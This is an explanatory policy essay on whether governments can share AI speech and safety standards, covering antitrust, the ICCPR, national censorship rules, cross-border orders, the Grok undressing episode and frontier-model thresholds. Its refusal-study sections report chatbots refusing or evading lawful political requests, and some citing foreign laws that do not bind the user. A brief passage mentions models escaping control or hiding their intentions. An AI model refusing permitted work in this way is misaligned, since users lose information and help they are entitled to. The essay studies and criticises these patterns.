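American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a safety standard can look like such an agreement. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI six days later, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

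The suit may fail, since several people saying the same thing in public is weak evidence that they made a deal. But a standards body's legal risk depends on what its members agree to do. American courts usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against its harm to competition, so agreeing on a common way to measure biological risk should be fairly safe legally. Courts are much harsher on competitors who agree to produce less. A promise not to release any model that fails the test would do the most for safety, but its legal risk falls somewhere between those two cases.

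Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker and might be enough for shared tests, but it wouldn't stop private customers from suing over a joint decision to delay a model.

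A 2004 American law gives standards organisations some protection from damages if they are open, balanced and allow appeals, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part. Government supervision could protect those companies too. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix commission rates, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. The three AI companies may therefore have lost both their best defence against an antitrust suit and their best means of enforcement by going ahead without a supervisor.

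## Can governments agree on one standard for AI speech?

Engineers may be able to agree on how to test a model's knowledge of biology, but they can't decide whether Pelham's model should discuss a political event that one government has banned as a topic. A world authority over content rules would need a text that most governments had already accepted. The only serious candidate is international human rights law, especially the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which about 175 countries have joined.

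### The Covenant's rules on speech

Article 19 of the Covenant gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". It applies "regardless of frontiers", so in principle it covers an Indian user's question to an American chatbot. A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes a three-part test:

1. **Legality.** A law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
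2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other aim counts.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The government must choose the least intrusive measure that works, and the damage to free speech must not outweigh the benefit.

Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document, gives six factors for deciding when such speech is serious enough to be a crime: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the intent to incite, the content and form of the words, how widely they spread, and how likely they are to cause harm (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama et al., 2025).

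Those factors suit a politician addressing a crowd but are awkward to apply to a chatbot, which has no political status and answers one person at a time. A court would probably have to ask what the user meant to do with the answer.

Pelham's problem is easier. If the government that forbids discussion of the political event relies on a law against "harming national unity", the law would probably fail the first part of the test because nobody can tell what it covers. The government could name public order as its aim, but it would struggle to show that suppressing an accurate paragraph was the least intrusive way to keep order. Pelham's case is therefore fairly clear under the Covenant, but the government would disagree, and no court with power over it would settle the matter.

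### Who has accepted the Covenant, and on what terms

When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it attached a reservation, a formal refusal to accept part of a treaty. Under the United States' *Reservations and Declarations*, Article 20 does not authorise or require any action that would restrict speech protected by the American Constitution. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, points out that Article 20 requires governments to ban hate speech, while American courts forbid their government to do so. A world standard that included Article 20 would therefore require American officials to enforce rules that their own courts would strike down.

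Many other countries have attached conditions. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017) lists 17 countries with reservations or declarations on Article 20 and ten on Article 19. These figures overstate the disagreement, since at least ten of the 17 concern only war propaganda. Finland, for example, thought that banning such propaganda might endanger free expression. India's condition matters more for AI. India applies the Covenant's permitted restrictions in line with its own constitution, so Indian constitutional law would effectively determine how far India may limit a chatbot.

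China signed the Covenant in October 1998 but has not ratified it. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, explains that a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but that the specific articles don't yet bind China. China Digital Times reports that at a UN review of China's human rights record in January 2024, other governments urged it to ratify the Covenant and end widespread censorship. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024) records China's reply that the date of ratification depends on "when the relevant conditions in China are in place", and that it already protects online speech and manages the internet in accordance with the law.

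The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong, but it has resolved little disagreement there. China told the same review that it had fully taken the Covenant into account when it wrote Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. In 2022, the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, had called for the law's repeal. Both relied on the same text, but the committee can't make a government accept its interpretation.

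### Could companies apply the Covenant themselves?

If governments won't enforce a common standard, providers could adopt one voluntarily. David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on free expression, proposed this for social media companies in a report to the Human Rights Council, recommending that they apply human rights standards at every stage of their operations (Kaye, 2018). According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, he complained that companies had instead created their own "platform law", which was often unclear and inconsistent. Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, calls Kaye's report a turning point because international human rights law had originally covered only relations between states and individuals.

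Kaye thought human rights law would help companies resist authoritarian demands. This seems right, though incomplete. A company that rejects a censorship order by citing its own terms of service appears to put its preferences above a country's law. If it cites a treaty the government has joined, the government at least has to explain why the treaty doesn't apply.

But the Covenant needs substantial adaptation before a company can use it. Susan Benesch, who studies speech that leads to violence, notes in *But Facebook's Not a Country* that the Covenant mostly sets out a process for restricting speech and, with two exceptions, doesn't dictate what to restrict. She also points out that it doesn't accept profit as grounds for a restriction. A literal reading could stop Pelham from selling a homework helper that refuses to discuss other subjects.

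In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, Douek (2021) is suspicious of how quickly platforms known for their obsession with growth embraced human rights law, which is supposed to constrain them. One of her worries is that the law is too open-ended to constrain them much. If experts can apply the three-part test to the same post and reach different conclusions, a company can usually find a respectable legal argument for what it already wanted to do.

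*Expert Governance of Online Speech* (Dvoskin, 2023) argues that even companies that apply the law sincerely shift power to their own experts while giving the public an illusion of power. Kaye's supporters could answer that companies already decide these questions in private, and that having experts apply a public standard is an improvement. That answer has some merit, but users still wouldn't have a vote.

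Kaye and his critics were mostly arguing about users' posts. A social network that deletes a post silences its author, whereas a chatbot that refuses to answer a question mainly withholds information from the person who asked. Article 19 protects both people, but it is less clear that a right to seek information includes a right to have a particular company's software produce it, especially when the user can try another model.

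The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that the Covenant was not written with AI in mind and doesn't directly apply to private companies, but uses Articles 19 and 20 as a benchmark because they are global and relatively robust. In the think tank's later study, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues suggest how a provider might apply them. If a user asks whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory, the model can give the most reliable information or the range of views. If the user wants a social media post arguing that it did, the provider should refuse only for reasons that would pass the three-part test.

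The 2025 study also supports some of Douek's suspicion. A public commitment to the Covenant evidently doesn't do much by itself. Google, Anthropic and Meta had explicitly committed to following human rights law, yet the study found all three companies' hate speech policies too vague. Seven of the eight providers it examined had such policies, and none explained which legitimate aim the policy served.

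Governments may agree more easily on process. Sander distinguishes the content of a company's speech rules from the transparency and oversight that should surround them. Pelham could promise to tell users whenever it withholds an answer because of a government's demand, even if nobody agreed on which demands were justified. This would be a useful common rule, though governments that want to hide their censorship would probably resist it.

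### Six legal systems and eight chatbots

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues scored laws and policies affecting AI speech in six jurisdictions. A higher score means more protection for speech.

| Jurisdiction | Score | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.8% | Strong constitutional protection, with some state laws on matters such as political deepfakes |
| European Union | 91.3% | Strong rights in principle, but broad hate speech rules and vague duties about "systemic risk" |
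| Brazil | 85.8% | Strong constitutional protection, but increasing intervention against online harms |
| South Korea | 70.0% | Strict defamation laws |
| India | 58.5% | No dedicated AI law; a danger of over-removal and selective enforcement under existing laws |
| China | 12.0% | AI must conform to "socialist core values" and censorship rules |

The United States and Europe have very close total scores, but these scores don't show which speech each place restricts, so agreeing on a standard could still be hard. Two countries could get identical scores while one banned insults to religion and the other banned insults to politicians.

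The ranking also depends on a judgement that many governments would dispute. The study uses human rights law as its benchmark, but ranks the United States first even though it rejects the duty in Article 20 to ban incitement to hatred. The study's main concerns about the EU include its broad hate speech rules. A German lawyer might reasonably prefer a scale that also took points off countries for failing to protect minorities from incitement.

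To assess the chatbots, the researchers answered 27 questions about each model and its company, on topics such as usage policies, training and openness. They also gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts in August and September 2025. Twenty-four asked for the arguments for a view, such as that Taiwan is or isn't a sovereign state, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The researchers counted an answer as a response even if it added counterarguments, but as a refusal if it contradicted the request.

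| Model | Overall score | Gave arguments | Wrote posts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 65.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 60.3% | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 58.6% | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 58.4% | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 57.9% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 45.8% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
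| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 31.5% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 75% | 40% | 53% |

Only the two Chinese models refused any of the requests for arguments, and every refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers asked in English from an American university, so China's content rules seem to affect its models' answers, at least partly, even for users in other countries.

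National law doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 come from the same country, but Grok wrote all 40 posts and Claude wrote just over half. Companies can also change their models' behavior without a treaty. In a smaller test in February 2024, Anthropic's model responded to 36% of prompts and Google's to 46%, about half their later rates.

These results are limited because the researchers chose the subjects themselves, tried each prompt once, and tested only in English. The models are more than a year old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current chatbots. xAI got the best mark for its terms and policies, probably in part because it had no specific rules on hate speech or disinformation to criticise. Someone who thinks a responsible provider should have such rules would rank the companies differently.

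### Where governments already agree

Governments agree most clearly on child sexual abuse material, including images made with AI. The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), from the Évian summit, calls the prohibition of this material "a non-negotiable principle" in developing and deploying AI. It says the same about online grooming, sexual exploitation and sexual extortion. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the call, although several of these countries have very different laws on other speech.

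This material harms children directly, and no government defends it as a contribution to public debate, so a ban easily passes the three-part test. AI-made images are a slightly harder case because some depict no real child. But the G7 warned in an earlier call that such images could overburden the police and delay them in identifying real victims, which is a practical reason to ban them too.

Governments have nothing to gain by allowing images of child abuse, whereas a ruling party may benefit from a law against criticising the party. A protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was adopted in 2000, before AI image generators existed. It requires its members to criminalise this material, and both the United States and China have ratified it. Both have also joined the 1948 Genocide Convention, which covers another narrow category where agreement exists on paper: direct and public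 incitement to genocide.

Even on child abuse material, countries differ on the details. The G7 leaders promised to prohibit it "in accordance with national circumstances and legal frameworks", and American courts have protected some computer-made images that other countries ban. The agreement also has little binding force. According to the G7 Research Group, the digital ministers' principles call on the AI industry to endorse another set of voluntary principles. The deal seems "limited", as Dawn described it in *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

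Governments agree much less on the rest of the leaders' call, which asks providers to make chatbots safer for children through default settings, parental controls and age checks. They can all support protecting children from "age-inappropriate" content because the phrase leaves each country to decide what is inappropriate. A bedtime story with two fathers might be normal in Canada and illegal to show children in another country.

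### Evidence that would support a wider standard

The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists human rights as one of the Dialogue's four themes, but discussing a theme together falls far short of agreeing on a rule. The G7's ministers have until the end of 2026 to assess progress on their principles for protecting minors. If they agreed on a common test of whether a model will produce abuse material, and China adopted it too, that narrow agreement would have become a working standard, though it would reveal little about whether governments could agree on political speech.

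In a fairly cheap experiment, judges from the United States, Germany, Brazil, India and China could each apply the three-part test to the same 200 chatbot answers, without seeing one another's decisions. If they mostly agreed, Douek's worry about an open-ended law would look exaggerated, and an international body could begin with the categories they agreed on. If the American and German judges disagreed with each other about hate speech, and the Chinese judges disagreed with everyone else about politics, the Covenant would at best give governments a common vocabulary.

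The best evidence of agreement would be a government relaxing a restriction on chatbots because an outside body found that the restriction failed the test. This is possible in principle, since governments have changed their speech laws after losing at the European Court of Human Rights, which covers 46 countries. But those governments had already agreed to obey the court, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to obey a similar body on speech.

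## How one provider can obey conflicting speech laws

Without a common standard for speech, a provider with one model has to obey many different laws. It can handle most differences by following the strictest rule. For example, denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. No American law requires a chatbot to deny it, so a model that always refuses to do so complies in both countries.

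Speech laws truly conflict when one government requires what another forbids. If one country required chatbots to describe a disputed territory as its own and a neighbour banned the claim, no single answer would satisfy both. The provider could still give a different answer in each country, as long as each law covered only that country's users. The worst conflicts therefore come from governments that try to control what people in other countries read.

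### What four governments require

China has the most demanding rules for chatbots. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

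A national standard that took effect that month turns these values into something like an exam. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) has each provider build three banks of test questions:

- At least 2,000 questions cover 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to age discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Testers try at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.
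- At least 500 are questions the model should refuse. Testers try at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
- At least 500 are questions the model should answer. Testers again try at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The last question bank makes the standard much harder for a foreign provider to meet. It includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China, and its answers mustn't harm the national image. The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its purposes is to support compulsory registration.

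The EU's Digital Services Act leaves each member country to decide which speech is illegal. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, as the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes in a case about scam advertisements. The Act clearly covers a chatbot built into a large social network, but its coverage of stand-alone chatbots is less settled.

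India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to deal with synthetic media. Services that let people create realistic artificial images, audio or video must label them and embed information about their origin. Platforms generally have three hours to remove illegal material after a court or government order, down from 36 hours. Such a short deadline encourages companies to remove material before checking the law.

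A July 2025 US order on ideological neutrality covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless a user asks for them or can easily see them.

The American and Chinese rules come closest to a true conflict. If Pelham trained its model to uphold socialist values, the model would probably fail the American test. But Pelham could sell one version to American agencies and offer another to the Chinese public, since neither rule covers the other group. The labels India requires are easier still, because Pelham could put them on its images everywhere.

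### Courts and worldwide orders

Courts have been dealing with national speech laws on a worldwide internet since 2000, when the French anti-racism group LICRA and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo in Paris. French users could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on Yahoo's American auction site, and French law forbids displaying such objects. Yahoo said it couldn't tell which users were French. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked people their nationality. The judge ordered Yahoo to block French users or pay 100,000 francs a day.

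Yahoo soon banned most Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, though it denied that the order was the reason. It also asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable. It won in 2001 on free speech grounds, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without settling that question. The French order covered only users in France, so people elsewhere lost the listings because of Yahoo's own policy.

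Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). A distributor had passed off Equustek's network equipment as its own and kept selling a copy online despite court orders. Google removed hundreds of pages from its Canadian search results, but the distributor moved its products to new pages, and most of its customers were abroad. The court upheld an order to remove the distributor's websites from Google's results worldwide, because removing them only in Canada would not have stopped the harm. It stressed that the case was about illegal sales and did not seriously threaten free expression.

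Google then persuaded a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States, and asked the Canadian courts to cancel it. A judge in British Columbia refused in 2018 because the two countries' laws differed but didn't conflict. American law allowed Google to list the websites but didn't require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law.

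The EU's highest court was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). The EU's "right to be forgotten" lets people have some search results about themselves removed, and France's data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for removing those results only for European users. The court held that EU law didn't require worldwide removal, since other countries balance privacy against access to information differently. Google still had to discourage people in the EU from reaching the results through its foreign sites. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

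Nine days later, the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*. A Facebook user had called an Austrian Green politician a "corrupt oaf" and a member of a "fascist party", and an Austrian court had found the post unlawful. The EU court held that European law on internet services didn't prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove the post worldwide, within the limits of international law. The order could also cover equivalent posts, if Facebook could identify them without making its own legal assessment. That test would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which might reword the same insult each time.

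Australia's case against X is the closest parallel to a content dispute about AI. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a live-streamed church service in Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X blocked them in Australia, but Australians could still see them through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The regulator asked the Federal Court to order X to hide the posts from all users worldwide.

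Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend a temporary order to that effect. Australian law required X to take "all reasonable steps", and in his view these didn't include deciding what people in every other country could see. He also thought foreign courts would probably disregard such an order. The regulator dropped the case the next month.

The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does or the defendant would have lost under American law too. Congress passed it after a Saudi businessman won a libel case in London against the American author Rachel Ehrenfeld, although only 23 copies of her book had reached Britain. The Act would protect Pelham's American assets if its model insulted a foreign politician. But it covers only defamation, and it can't protect Pelham's money or staff abroad.

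Judges seem more willing to order worldwide removal for counterfeit goods than for political speech, but *Glawischnig-Piesczek* shows that this isn't a firm rule. Pelham's best defence against a worldwide order is probably to show that it can withhold the answer effectively in the country concerned.

### Five ways to comply

| Option | Cost to the provider | How users can evade it | Effect on users elsewhere |
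|---|---|---|---|
| One strict policy worldwide | Low to run, but a less useful product | Use another company's model | Large: everyone gets the strictest rules |
| Geoblocking | Low | Use a VPN | Small |
| Filters or instructions for each country | Moderate: people must write and test rules in each language | Use a VPN or reword the question | Small if they work as intended |
| Separately trained national models | High: each one needs its own training, tests and updates | Get access to another country's version | Small, unless someone reuses the model abroad |
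| Withdrawal | Loss of the market | Use a VPN or a reseller | None directly |

A strict worldwide policy gives the most restrictive government influence over everyone. If Pelham applied China's forbidden topics to all its users, a student in Toronto couldn't ask about the Tiananmen massacre. Even this might not satisfy China, whose standard also limits how often a model may refuse.

Geoblocking restricts people in other countries much less. VPNs can get around it, but most people don't bother to use one for a single question. AI providers have a further problem because they also sell to other businesses. If a company in Singapore builds an app on Pelham's model, Pelham's servers receive a request from Singapore even when the reader is in Shanghai. Pelham would have to require its customers to check readers' locations.

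A filter is a separate program that checks each question or answer and blocks some of them. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked many questions about elections, but fewer in German than in Polish or Spanish. Across five languages, it blocked 71.8% of the questions about EU elections and 91% of the equivalent questions about American ones. A country filter can therefore treat two citizens of the same country differently because they write in different languages.

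A provider can also add a hidden instruction that tells the model, for example, where the user is and which rules apply there. This takes little effort but can have odd side effects. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models that the user was in a particular country and then asked questions unrelated to location. One small model, told that its user was in Kyrgyzstan, mentioned the country in an exercise about vowel sounds. An instruction about one banned topic could also change answers on harmless topics.

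A national model gives the provider more control, and the provider could usually make one by training its worldwide model further on the local rules. That might make sense for a market as large as China or India, but hardly for one as small as Luxembourg. The provider would also have to repeat the training whenever it improved the worldwide model.

Withdrawal is the simplest option legally, and some companies choose it. Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 and told users when it had removed results. In 2010, after a hacking attack, it stopped censoring and redirected users to its site in Hong Kong. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. Withdrawing lets a company keep to its principles, but people in the country may then have only censored alternatives.

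### Why a trained refusal is hard to keep in one country

A server can check a visitor's approximate location before sending a web page. Behaviour that a model learns in training is much harder to confine to one country. Training changes the model's weights, which are the same for readers in Shanghai and Paris, so the provider can't delete one country's version of an answer as it would delete a page. Training a model to avoid discussing one event may also make it avoid similar events.

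Publishing the weights also lets others run the model without the provider's filters. The official app for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on topics such as Tiananmen, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), but some of the censorship is in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this censorship even carries over to smaller models that other developers train on R1's answers.

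The restriction isn't permanent, since outside groups have retrained R1 to answer more freely. So once a model's weights are public, its developer can't limit a restriction to its home country or stop people abroad from removing it.

Censorship in a model's weights can take the form of stock replies as well as refusals. *R1dacted* (2025) tested an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, on 10,030 questions that tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 refused only 48, but it gave 1,296 stock replies that praised China and didn't answer the question, so a regulator that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

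Governments can also influence foreign models without issuing orders. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* on Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from those media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. Reproducing a phrase does not mean adopting its politics, but a model trained on the open internet will absorb some governments' messages.

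### How much refusals vary

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models and five American ones from 2023 and 2025, using 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most of the models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the American ones refused less than 3% of the time. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than where the developer was based.

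Wrong answers can be harder to notice than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology doesn't explain it. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation explains the gap, but the Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect.

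In a later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. To isolate the subject of the request more carefully, they used three versions of each request that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
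|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed to official channels. The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government, so they seem to react to collective action as well as to criticism.

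The American models' results are more surprising. No Chinese law requires an American company to refuse an English speaker's request for help with a petition, yet its model was far more likely to refuse when the petition was in China. The company may have wanted to protect users from arrest, or the model may have learned to refuse from its training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

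Language changed how the Chinese models avoided helping. In Chinese, 23% of their answers to political requests were evasions rather than open refusals, compared with 2% in English. The gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was also much smaller in Chinese. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models refused questions about political figures especially often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese.

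The best evidence that restrictions reach people in other countries comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven kinds of request to ten models in March 2026. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and five that don't, including Chile and Japan. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia and collected 13,524 answers.

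The models refused 14% of requests for a critical protest flyer or satirical poem about the freer places, and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer criticising Thailand's king, citing Thai law against insulting the monarchy, although that law didn't bind an Australian user. The board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal isn't reliable, so the real cause could be different.

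Local law doesn't make this outcome inevitable. xAI's Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the freer places and 30% of those about the restrictive ones. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a government, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. Because every request came from Australia, the results don't show how a model's answers change when the user moves to another country.

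Pelham could run a similar test cheaply before a release by swapping the country names in a few hundred requests and comparing the answers. If its model helped criticise the British king but not the Thai one, Pelham would at least know about the difference and could decide whether to keep it.

### Grok in January 2026

The clearest recent test of national power over an AI provider involved xAI's chatbot Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok digitally undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, as saying that at least 23,000 of the resulting images sexualised children.

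Global Government Forum's *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images* reports that French prosecutors began investigating after two members of parliament contacted them on 2 January. According to Storyboard18, India's IT ministry ordered X to stop Grok from generating obscene content, and the European Commission told the company to keep all its documents about Grok.

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Ng and Tarigan (2026) report in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that Malaysia followed the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI demanding stronger safeguards. According to Marketing-Interactive, the regulator called the block "preventive and proportionate" while legal proceedings continued.

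The pressure then grew quickly. India announced that X had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later, 28 civil society groups urged Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). DW reported that California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day.

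X gave way that evening and used several of the options at once. It stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and applied this worldwide. It limited image creation through the account to paying subscribers, whom the authorities could identify more easily. It also geoblocked the generation of images of real people in underwear or bikinis where such images were illegal.

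Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks, according to a Reuters round-up in The Herald (2026).

The blocks may have pushed X to act, since it changed Grok within five days of the first one. But nobody can separate their effect from the effects of the investigations and the threat to X's place in the app stores. The episode does show that governments without a frontier AI industry can act against a foreign provider within a weekend, if they are willing to cut off their own citizens' access temporarily.

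Geoblocking was a poor solution for fake sexual images, which harm the person depicted wherever the viewer is. If someone in a country with no relevant law makes such an image of a woman in Jakarta, Indonesia's geoblock does not protect her. X's worldwide limit on editing photographs was therefore more useful than its country-by-country rule.

Even after the changes, a June investigation found that Grok was still hosting explicit AI-generated images of famous women (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the ones it had. The question is fair because the Commission's case had been open for ten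 months by then.

### Pelham's answer in four countries

Suppose that the government forbidding companies to discuss the political event is China's. Pelham can then treat its four markets as follows.

In the United States, Pelham should answer. No law forbids it, and the Constitution would protect Pelham if the government tried to forbid it. In a version for federal agencies, hiding the event to please a foreign government would probably break the rule on truthfulness.

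Pelham should also answer in the European Union, where an accurate account of a foreign event isn't illegal merely because a foreign government dislikes it. It should give the same answer to users there who ask in Chinese, since it should choose its rules by the user's location, not language.

In India, Pelham should answer and add the required label to any realistic picture of the event that the user requests. If Indian officials order Pelham to withhold the answer, it can challenge the order in court and, if it loses, apply the restriction only in India.

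**China.** To become fully legal, Pelham would have to register, pass the tests and answer other questions about Chinese politics in an approved way, not just withhold one answer. It would probably need a separate model and a local partner. If it wants to keep its unregistered service, the least harmful compromise is to block the answer in China and tell users that a government restriction is the reason, much as Google did in 2006. The authorities may block the whole service anyway.

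Pelham should leave China if it can stay only by giving a false answer. People who see a refusal at least know that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere. An invented account of the event would mislead them, and if Pelham trained that account into its main model, it could mislead people in the other three markets too.

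## Can governments agree on how much risk is acceptable?

Pelham can follow different speech rules in different countries, but the danger from its new model would cross borders, so all four governments have reason to want a common rule on releases. To write one, they would have to agree on how likely the model is to cause a disaster and how likely a disaster must be before they stop a release.

Measuring the danger is a technical task, and although scientists may disagree, more trials and better data should bring them closer together. Deciding how much danger to accept is a value judgment that depends on how much a government cares about new medicines, economic growth and deaths abroad. Food regulators separate the two jobs, and an AI authority could do the same.

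The separation isn't perfect, since someone has to choose which dangers to measure. A government worried about terrorism will want to test whether a model helps novices work with pathogens, while one worried about losing control of AI will want to test whether a model hides its intentions. But governments can usually settle this by running both tests, which is much easier than agreeing on what result should stop a release.

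### Thresholds now in law

Laws on frontier models mostly do not specify how much risk is acceptable. They use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models deserve attention, then require the providers of those models to take steps such as testing and reporting.

| Law or framework | Computing power used in training | Other criteria | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
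| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can add models below the line, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong above it | Notify the Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, prevent theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report critical incidents |
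| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same revenue test | Similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | None | Grades risk by a system's use, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use | Recommendations, with no legal force of their own |

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a Washington think tank. California's law deserves the closest attention because how the state implements it will affect AI governance around the world, as Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report.

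SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, so lawyers could disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of 51 deaths is "material".

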